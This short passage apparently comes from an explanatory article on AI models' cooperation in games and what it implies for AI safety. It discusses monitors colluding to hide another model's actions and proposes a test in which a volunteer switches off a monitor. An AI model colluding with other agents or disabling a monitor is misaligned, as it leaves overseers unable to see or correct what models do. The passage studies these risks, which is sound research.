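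Whether behaviour in the game predicts behaviour at work matters for safety methods in which one model monitors another, because these methods fail if the monitor helps the other model hide its actions. A monitor willing to lose points for another agent's sake could be less reliable than a selfish one. However, Cassel and colleagues point out that no study has established that concern for other agents' welfare leads current models to collude in this way.

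To test whether models consider a group's aim, experimenters could keep the payoffs the same and change what the volunteer does. The volunteer would repair a test in one version and switch off a monitor in the other. A model that volunteered equally often in both would be a useful colleague only in the first.
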